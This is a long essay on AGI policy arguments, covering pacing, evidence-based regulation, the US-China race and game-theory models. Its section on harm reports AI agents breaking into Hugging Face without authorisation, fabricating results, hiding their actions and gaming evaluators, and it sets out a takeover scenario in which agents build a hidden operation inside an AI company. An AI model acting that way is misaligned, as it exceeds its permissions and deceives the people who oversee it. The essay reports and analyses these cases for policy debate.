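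Amodei distinguishes pacing from stopping. In the sequel, published on 30 November, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*), but he now wanted the law to enforce a slower pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles he proposed for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching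 improvements in safety, though Amodei did not propose specific levels.

### Whether AGI could cause severe and irreversible harm

The most discussed evidence for this premise is the July break-in at Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another without permission. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions.

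Two months earlier, METR had documented 44 other cases of misalignment, in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

The incident does not show that AI can cause irreversible harm. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards. It said that the tests did not reflect normal operating conditions and that no OpenAI customer data was affected, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Hugging Face recovered well enough for Nvidia to agree in September to buy it for $12.9 billion.

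It also does not show that the agents wanted power, since they were mostly trying to get a good score on a test. One reader of Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggested that talk of "rogue agency" may be unnecessary, because hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful to any system trying very hard to finish its task.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, read the evidence very differently. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months before, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries that agents with somewhat more ambition and patience could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, then recruit each more capable model as the company builds it. She thought agents would probably be able to start such an operation within six months, which is a much weaker prediction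 than a takeover in that time.

Amodei's extrapolation is more modest. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be severe, but societies recover from losses of that size.

Even if the agents only wanted a better score, which is the simpler reading of their motives, a company whose servers go down loses as much as it would if they had wanted power. Motive matters more to the claim that the harm would be irreversible. An agent that only wants to pass a test has no reason to continue once the test is over, whereas a takeover would require aims that outlast any particular task. The evidence about the agents' aims is mixed, because some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. The events of 2026 therefore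 support the claim of severe harm fairly well, but the claim of irreversible harm still depends on a forecast about more capable systems.

The incident is enough to support the premise, which is only that AGI *could* cause such harm. How much a government should do to prevent that harm depends on how likely it is, which the incident doesn't show.

### Whether the evidence will arrive in time

Governments could reasonably wait if researchers were about to find out how dangerous AGI is, but Amodei doubts that governments have time. Amodei's June essay compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

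Even if politics moved faster, the most convincing evidence of an unprecedented harm would still be the harm itself. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights when it broke apart after its tenth launch in 1986, and the earlier successes had made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this example to argue that a good record so far can mislead people about rare disasters.

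Their paper responds to people who want AI policy to be "evidence-based". In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for rules based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's *marginal* risk, the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

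Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made a more careful case, asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, meaning ones that are costly or hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor, who were sceptical of any distinct step to AGI, go further in their book *AI Snake Oil*. They argue that estimating the probability of AGI risk is meaningless because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

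This is a serious objection. Governments that restrict an industry because of an unmeasured danger can do a lot of damage and may find it hard to admit the mistake later. If nobody can say what evidence would justify a restriction, there is also no clear basis for lifting it.

Casper and colleagues argue that people who demand evidence often overlook how it is produced. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report that researchers could learn from. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may be used in court. A legislator who waits for evidence may therefore be waiting for companies to volunteer information that could cost them money.

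Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. *Process* regulation governs how developers work, as a rule on nutrition labels does. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone an ingredient ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels produce information. The paper lists 15 process rules that would produce information about AI, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one, a national AI safety institute.

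The Hugging Face incident illustrates their point. OpenAI invited outside investigators, but it set the terms, limited them to one week of the agents' activity and gave them only a few days in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies did not have to report such incidents.

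Casper and colleagues are less persuasive when they compare the evidence-based camp with the tobacco industry. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", which is strikingly similar to recent speeches about AI. But the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was denying the evidence. No comparable body of evidence shows that AGI would cause a catastrophe, so the same words are more reasonable now than they were then. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group, including a vice president at Meta, had commercial ties that the group's article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they do not make its argument wrong.

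In practice, the two camps have moved closer together. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed California's transparency law in September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers, so it is largely process regulation. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and many of the same colleagues wrote that policy should not only follow evidence but also help produce it faster.

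That agreement does not extend to slowing down. A ban is a substantive rule, and so is a rule that stops a company from using its best model for three months. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a legitimate, though not decisive, argument for postponing substantive rules. Their reply refutes the claim that governments should do nothing until they know more, but it does not justify a pause.

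Amodei has been on both sides of this dispute. In January 2026 he criticised people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", a remark Zvi quotes with irritation in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Lawfare reports that he has also insisted that the search for evidence be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Process rules ought to meet that condition. If embedded evaluators spent two years inside the leading companies and found steadily fewer incidents while the models grew more capable, the case for slowing down would weaken.

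### What delay would achieve

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control AGI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do all these things, and he calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight into how AI goes wrong. He thinks alignment researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

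On this view, a month of delay is more useful once the available models resemble the dangerous ones, because researchers can learn more from studying them. Similarly, a medical researcher learns more from a month studying patients than from a month studying bacteria, even if the disease is the same.

Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023 works for alignment research, but the time could have been used for other things. The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for independent experts to audit, and policymakers to speed up work on regulation. None of that required more capable models. Six months would not have been enough for everything the signatories wanted, but laws take years to write, so an earlier start would have been useful. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and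 the public could have used that time in 2023 as well.

A delay at Anthropic offers some evidence of how companies now use extra time. The company postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, Diario TI reports. Anthropic could have fixed these problems without a delay, and the count does not measure how much safer the next model will be, but it does suggest that the company had plenty of useful work to do.

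Some critics accept the danger but think the proposed delays are far too small. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants a halt rather than a slowdown, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

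Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that once recursive self-improvement takes off there will be six more generations of models before AI reaches the level he fears. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the period Amodei proposes for legislation, would total 12 to 18 months. Only the legal version could therefore provide most of the "extra year or two" that he says researchers need. Even these totals are maximums, because a company can use its older models to keep preparing the next one while it waits.

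Zvi's more basic complaint, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Amodei asserts that the right choices can make the risks very small without arguing for it. Extra time helps a great deal if aligning a superintelligence mainly takes careful work, but if it requires a discovery that nobody is close to making, a company could spend 18 months being careful and be no nearer to safety.

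Others fear that delay could make things worse. A rival might not slow down, and the employees who signed the July statement conceded that no laboratory could realistically do so alone. Progress could also jump after a pause. If companies stopped training for a year but kept installing chips and tripled their computing power, their first new model could be a much larger advance than any before it, and safety methods tested on the last model might not work on it.

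A better design ties the delay to a test result instead of a fixed period. Alaga and Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. Developers would test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause theirs. Work would resume only once safety precautions met agreed thresholds. This avoids the question of how many months are enough, and nobody pauses if the tests find nothing dangerous. But somebody has to set the thresholds, and Amodei's proposal leaves them unspecified.

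*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* asks people who oppose slowing down mainly because they find the danger silly or extremely unlikely whether they would support restraint if they changed their minds about the danger. If so, their disagreement is about whether the harm is possible. If not, they think restraint does not work or has too many drawbacks, and more incidents like the one at Hugging Face will not persuade them.

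### What delay would cost

Amodei opens his essay with the case against delaying AI. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI leads to cures sooner, slowing it down means some people die who would otherwise have lived.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used cases like this to argue that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. A country that rejects nuclear power as unproven may burn more coal, which also harms people. The principle seems to favor one option only because its supporters ignore some of the risks.

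The objection applies well to AGI. Building it threatens human health, so under the *Wingspread Statement* its developers must first prove that it is safe. Delaying it also threatens human health, by postponing cures, so those who want to delay it should have to prove that delay is safe. Neither side can prove its case. The *Wingspread Statement* does require people to examine every alternative, "including no action", but it doesn't explain how to choose when every alternative threatens somebody.

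Sunstein's objection does little damage to the weak form, because "cost-effective" already requires comparing the risks on both sides. Supporters of pacing can accept that requirement, along with the narrower principle Sunstein accepted for catastrophes. Under that principle, special precautions can be reasonable when the worst outcome is terrible enough and nobody can estimate its probability, provided that people also count the precautions' downsides.

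Defenders of the precautionary argument can also argue that a delayed benefit usually arrives eventually, while nobody benefits from AI after an extinction. This is true for humanity as a whole, but patients who die during the delay miss the benefit. The argument also supports a slowdown better than a permanent ban, since a ban might mean that some cures never arrive.

How much society would lose from a slowdown depends on what people compare it with. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, halving the current rate would return the company to its pace before October 2025, when few people complained that progress was too slow. Existing models would also stay on sale during a slowdown, and hospitals and laboratories are still learning to use them. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would sacrifice even less, because companies could still sell the new model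 during the wait.

### A worked example

The last two premises involve amounts, so it helps to write the argument as a comparison. Delay is worthwhile when

(chance of catastrophe) × (share of that chance removed by delay) × (loss) > (benefits forgone).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose three advisers agree that an AI catastrophe costing $10 trillion has a 10% chance of happening, and that delaying AI by a year would forgo $200 billion in benefits. The expected loss without a delay is 10% of $10 trillion, or $1 trillion, so a delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 20% of the risk. The advisers disagree only about how much of the risk a delay would remove.

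| What the adviser expects from a year's delay | Share of the risk removed | Expected saving | Verdict, at a cost of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers use the time well | 50% | $500 billion | Delay |
| Not much changes | 5% | $50 billion | Do not delay |
| A less careful developer takes the lead | −10% | −$100 billion | Do not delay, even if it costs nothing |

Halving or doubling the chance of catastrophe can leave an adviser's conclusion unchanged. If the first adviser halves it to 5%, the expected saving falls to $250 billion and delay is still worthwhile. If the second doubles it to 20%, the saving rises to $100 billion and delay is still not worthwhile. The second adviser now thinks a catastrophe is four times as likely as the first does, but only the first wants to delay. For the third adviser, a higher chance of catastrophe strengthens the case against delay.

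This has limits, because at a 1% chance of catastrophe even the first adviser should oppose the delay, and at 50% even the second should support it. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible and someone who thinks disaster is likely do disagree about the danger. But many of the people arguing over pacing in late 2026 agree that the danger is considerable, and disagree mostly about how much of it a given measure would remove. When Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, he is claiming that a measure can remove a large share of the danger. Zvi doubts that careful work alone would remove that much. Casar thinks that only a ban would remove enough, and accepts a much larger loss of benefits to get it.

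The comparison also shows how Amodei and Häggström could both be right about a short wait. Suppose a full year removes 30% of the risk, and that both the reduction and the cost grow in proportion to the delay. Häggström's 84 days would then remove about 7% of the risk, worth $69 billion, at a cost of $46 billion. The wait is worthwhile, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 10% to 9.3%.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

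A comparison like this can be abused to make almost any precaution look worthwhile, because a large enough loss multiplied by even a tiny probability is still huge. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks the mathematician Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward the next day. Pascal does not believe the promise, but the reward is so large that he should hand over the wallet by his own method of calculating.

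When precautionary arguments about AGI count future generations, even a tiny risk of extinction can justify almost any delay. Suppose human extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. If the chance of it is one in a million and a year's delay reduces that chance by a tenth, the delay saves a billion lives on average. A government that accepted this calculation would also have to accept almost any other scheme whose promoter could describe a way for it to prevent extinction.

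People who worry about AGI mainly reply that they do not think the probability is tiny. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is far above one in a million, and so is 1%. At such probabilities, the argument can work without counting future generations. If there is a 1% chance of losing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, and a year's delay removes a tenth of that risk, the delay saves 8 million lives on average. That could well exceed the number lost because cures arrive later. If the chance is one in a million, the delay saves 800 lives on average, probably fewer than the later cures would have saved.

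A useful test of an argument for delay is to count only people now alive. If the argument still holds, it does not depend on astronomical numbers of future people. It does still depend on the probability of catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can meaningfully estimate. If they are right, nobody has grounds to call that probability tiny either.

Delay might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an extinction, but it might have the same chance of leaving humanity without the AI that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. If both chances are only imagined, they cancel out. Before acting, a government can reasonably ask for more, such as an account of how the disaster would happen and some evidence that part of it has already occurred. Cotra's account of a hidden operation inside an AI company has at least some early support, because agents have already coordinated in secret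 and broken into other systems. Nobody has yet observed the later steps, in which the agents survive discovery and take over the company.

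## The argument that AGI is a race to be won

Many politicians who expect AGI want to build it faster. They argue from three premises:

1. The first country to have AGI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage over every other.
2. A rival, nearly always China, is trying to get there first.
3. Slowing down would hand that rival the lead.

Proponents of the race argument conclude that the United States should speed up and regulate lightly. Their argument requires the advantage to be lasting as well as decisive. A country that could defeat anyone for a month before its rival caught up would gain little unless it was prepared to use its advantage during that month.

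### American leaders on the race

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear government contracts. The secretary of defense would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders ahead of others.

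The recommendation did not mention safety, and it conflated AGI with superintelligence. Its definition began with systems "as good as or better than" people and ended with ones that "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

By autumn 2026 the US government's standard reply to anyone who wanted less or slower AI was that the country was in a race with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. His immediate target seems to have been Americans who object to data centres near their homes. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he also said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

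When Amodei called for slower progress later that week, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). On 15 September Johnson ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

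Johnson added that companies were free to slow down. But a voluntary pause would shrink the United States' lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length, so he was objecting to government control at least as much as to lost time. He also supported independent auditors and transparency from developers, which is close to the first step in Amodei's plan. Someone can therefore accept all three premises and still want a good deal of regulation, as long as it does not slow development much.

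### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a popular essay that AGI would "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", a line that Lindsay (2025) quotes critically in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, made the argument more specifically to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% in the field. Such a workforce might find enough weaknesses in an enemy's networks for a single cyberattack to leave the enemy unable to launch its own.

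In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not give a country a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. The attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from networks. An attack that destroyed 99% of 300 warheads would leave three, enough to destroy three cities. Fearon concludes that even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and getting AGI first does not protect a country from that.

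A country might still gain a large economic advantage from AGI, but only by putting it to use. Mitre told the senators that in military history, being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly concludes that a country with AGI would gain power only if the system could do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which will not always be true.

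### Whether it would last

The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the project. The monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948.

AGI might be easier to steal than a bomb, because a thief could copy the files. CNAS advises American policymakers to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. Chinese officials can make the same sensible plan, so the first country to build AGI may not keep its advantage for long.

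Recursive self-improvement could make a lead grow. Suppose the leading country is 12 months ahead, and AI then doubles its rate of progress while its rival continues at the old rate. A year later, the leader has made two years' worth of progress and the rival has made one, so the gap has widened to 24 months. This is the best reason to think that being first might matter permanently. But the argument assumes that the rival cannot speed up its own research with slightly older AI or copy the leader's methods.

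If Brockman was right that OpenAI had reached AGI by 3 September, the United States had already won the race. Yet five days later Bessent was warning of what would happen if China won it. Supporters of racing can reply that they meant something more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, but then they need to say what it is. If the definition of AGI changes with each new model, the leader never has a reason to slow down.

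### What China is trying to build

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had both declared AGI their goal by early 2025, but the government's aims are less clear. CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and found some truth in each. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

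China's official AI targets have mostly been about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aimed for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A factory that uses a modest model to spot faulty welds helps meet those targets whether or not anybody builds AGI.

The USCC, the commission that had recommended a Manhattan Project, has since published research on this strategy. *Two Loops* (2026) describes Chinese developers releasing open models, which anyone can download and which need less computing power to deploy well. Manufacturers use these models, generating industrial data that can improve the next system. The paper warns that China may build an advantage this way even if limits on its training compute succeed. The United States could then reach AGI first and still fall behind in manufacturing.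 RAND (2026) accordingly treats the race to AGI as one of five. The others include races to gain military power from AI and to adopt it across the economy.

Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", NDTV Profit reports. Gao does not speak for the government, but his remark suggests that China may want to keep up with the United States to prevent American dominance, a goal that does not require reaching AGI first.

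The Manhattan Project also shows the danger of misjudging a rival. Its scientists began work because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. China's AI industry is much more advanced than the German bomb programme was, and its open models are nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to the September report in The Straits Times. This makes China a serious competitor in AI, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government is betting on AGI.

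### Whether slowing down would hand over the lead

China's reaction to Amodei's pacing proposal gave some support to Bessent's claim that China won't pause. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", and Xi dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Amodei wanted democratic countries to coordinate before seeking agreements with authoritarian ones. It is unclear from China's rejection of that plan how it would respond to one it had helped design.

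How much the United States would lose by waiting first depends on the size of its lead over China. Trump said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If it is a year, one wait of 90 days would leave China about nine months behind. Six such waits would use up even a lead of a year and a half, if China kept its present pace.

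China might not keep that pace. On 8 September, American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from leading American models. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, slower progress in America also slows them, while faster progress gives them better models to copy. Preventing the copying would protect America's lead without the need to build faster.

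Bessent argued for speed because China might pull ahead, whereas Trump wanted to keep going because America was so far in front. Accepting both reasons would rule out slowing down whatever the size of the lead. The size matters, though, because a country 18 months ahead could spend three months testing its systems and still be ahead, while a country with a one-month lead could not.

### How a race could provoke an attack

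In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, accept that superintelligence could be decisive but oppose a Manhattan Project to build it. They argue that rivals who expected to lose everything would try to stop the project. A rival might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. They think the threat of sabotage already discourages any country from racing for dominance, and call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want the United States to maintain that deterrent, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete by other means, such as making more of its own chips.

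Deterrence works best when both sides know what would provoke an attack. Training a dangerous AI system is harder to recognise than a missile launch, because the data centre looks much like one training a better chatbot. If the forbidden act is "approaching superintelligence", each government has to guess when the other has committed it, using the same vague definition that a court would struggle to apply.

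In Kreps and colleagues, the RAND strategist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Even if Fearon is right that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, a government that fears it can might start a war by attacking first. A victim of covert sabotage may also not know who did it, which makes threats of retaliation less convincing. CNAS advises American officials to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project.

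In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing for the transition to AGI, however fast it happens. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient to attack and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that can absorb an attack has less need to strike first, and it doesn't have to predict who will reach AGI or when.

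Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a more unusual case for speed. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when each government is unsure what the others have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, sees speed itself as the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which countries have little reason to offer if they think the winner takes everything.

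### When racing pays

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the race as a game between two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risks. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI, and it gains more than the other.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the game works. The country that gets AGI first gains 10 points and the other gains 2. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect 6 points on average. If one goes fast and the other goes slowly, the fast one is certain to be first. If either goes fast, each country loses 2 points in this table because of the extra danger.

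| Extra danger costs 2 | China slow | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US slow** | US 6, China 6 | US 0, China 8 |
| **US fast** | US 8, China 0 | US 4, China 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma of the RAND title, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China goes slowly, the United States gets 8 points by racing and 6 by going slowly. If China races, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 0 by going slowly. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 points each, although both would have got 6 by going slowly.

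The next table raises the cost of the extra danger to 5.

| Extra danger costs 5 | China slow | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US slow** | US 6, China 6 | US −3, China 5 |
| **US fast** | US 5, China −3 | US 1, China 1 |

Now a country does best to go slowly if its rival does, earning 6 points rather than 5. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. But if its rival races, a country still does best to race, so two countries that distrust each other can both end up with 1 point. In this example, the United States should go slowly only if it is more than 80% sure that China will too. If the danger took away 8 points, 50% would be enough. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that when the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, though countries may still race.

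Inspections could provide the missing confidence when the danger subtracts 5 points. They could also help when it subtracts only 2, provided that each country can detect cheating quickly and speed up before the cheater gains a lead. Neither country could then expect to get the 8 points for racing alone, so in practice they would be choosing between 6 points each and 4 points each.

Real countries are not in equal positions. Suppose the United States is so far ahead that it has a 90% chance of being first if both countries move at the same speed. If both went slowly, it could expect 9.2 points and China only 2.8. The United States would then have no reason to break the agreement, even when the danger takes away 2 points, because racing alone would bring it 8. China would have much to gain by cheating if a secret sprint could overtake a slow-moving United States. This helps explain why Washington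 would want strict inspections, and why the *Global Times* might see a slowdown as a way to preserve America's lead.

The inspections would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both countries' military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. That would help with weapons, but a company's civilian model can also speed up the race to AGI. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use more easily than read a rival's code. But METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training compute suggests that inspectors relying on those measures would miss some progress.

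### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. At the end of their Washington summit in September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's one-page statement gave few details. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share its technology.

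In early November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue would let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also covers communication about serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face attacked a Chinese company, a call from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, but neither government learns through the channel how fast the other is developing AI.

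The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent, the main source for the American account, said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that competition for AI supremacy would continue. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres.

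The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The words Xinhua attributed to Xi do not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the official Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI. If one country let AI launch a major attack without human approval and the other accused it of breaking the agreement Bessent described, the first could reply that Bessent's description went further than the Chinese wording.

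## Whether concern about AGI crowds out present harms

People who want to slow down AGI and people who want to win the race to it agree that governments should be thinking about it. Many people who study the harm AI already does think AGI gets far too much attention. They claim that this crowds out present harms, meaning that it reduces the attention, money or law devoted to problems such as today's systems wrongly rejecting, accusing or spying on people.

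Research on present harms can receive a smaller share of AI funding without being crowded out. Suppose a foundation spends $4 million of its $10 million AI budget on research into biased algorithms. Alarm about AGI leads it to double the budget, and bias research now gets $5 million of the $20 million. Its share has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the researchers have $1 million more. Alarm about AGI has crowded out their work only if the foundation would otherwise have given them more than $5 million, and nobody can observe that directly.

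The claim comes in four versions:

- *Public attention.* People who hear about AGI worry less about present harms.
- *Research money.* Funders pay for work on AGI with money that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.
- *Legislative time.* Lawmakers pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms because they are busy with AGI.
- *Seats at the table.* People who build AGI or worry about it take places that would otherwise have gone to those AI has harmed, or to their representatives.

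The claim that concern about AGI crowds out present harms may be true in some versions and false in others. Voters can worry about both, but a hearing has a limited number of places for witnesses, so one who speaks about AGI may take the place of one who would have spoken about present harms.

### The critics' case

"Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, warned that ever larger language models would reproduce the biases in their training text and use a great deal of energy. When the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They objected that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" of AI, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and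 the concentration of power in a few hands (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

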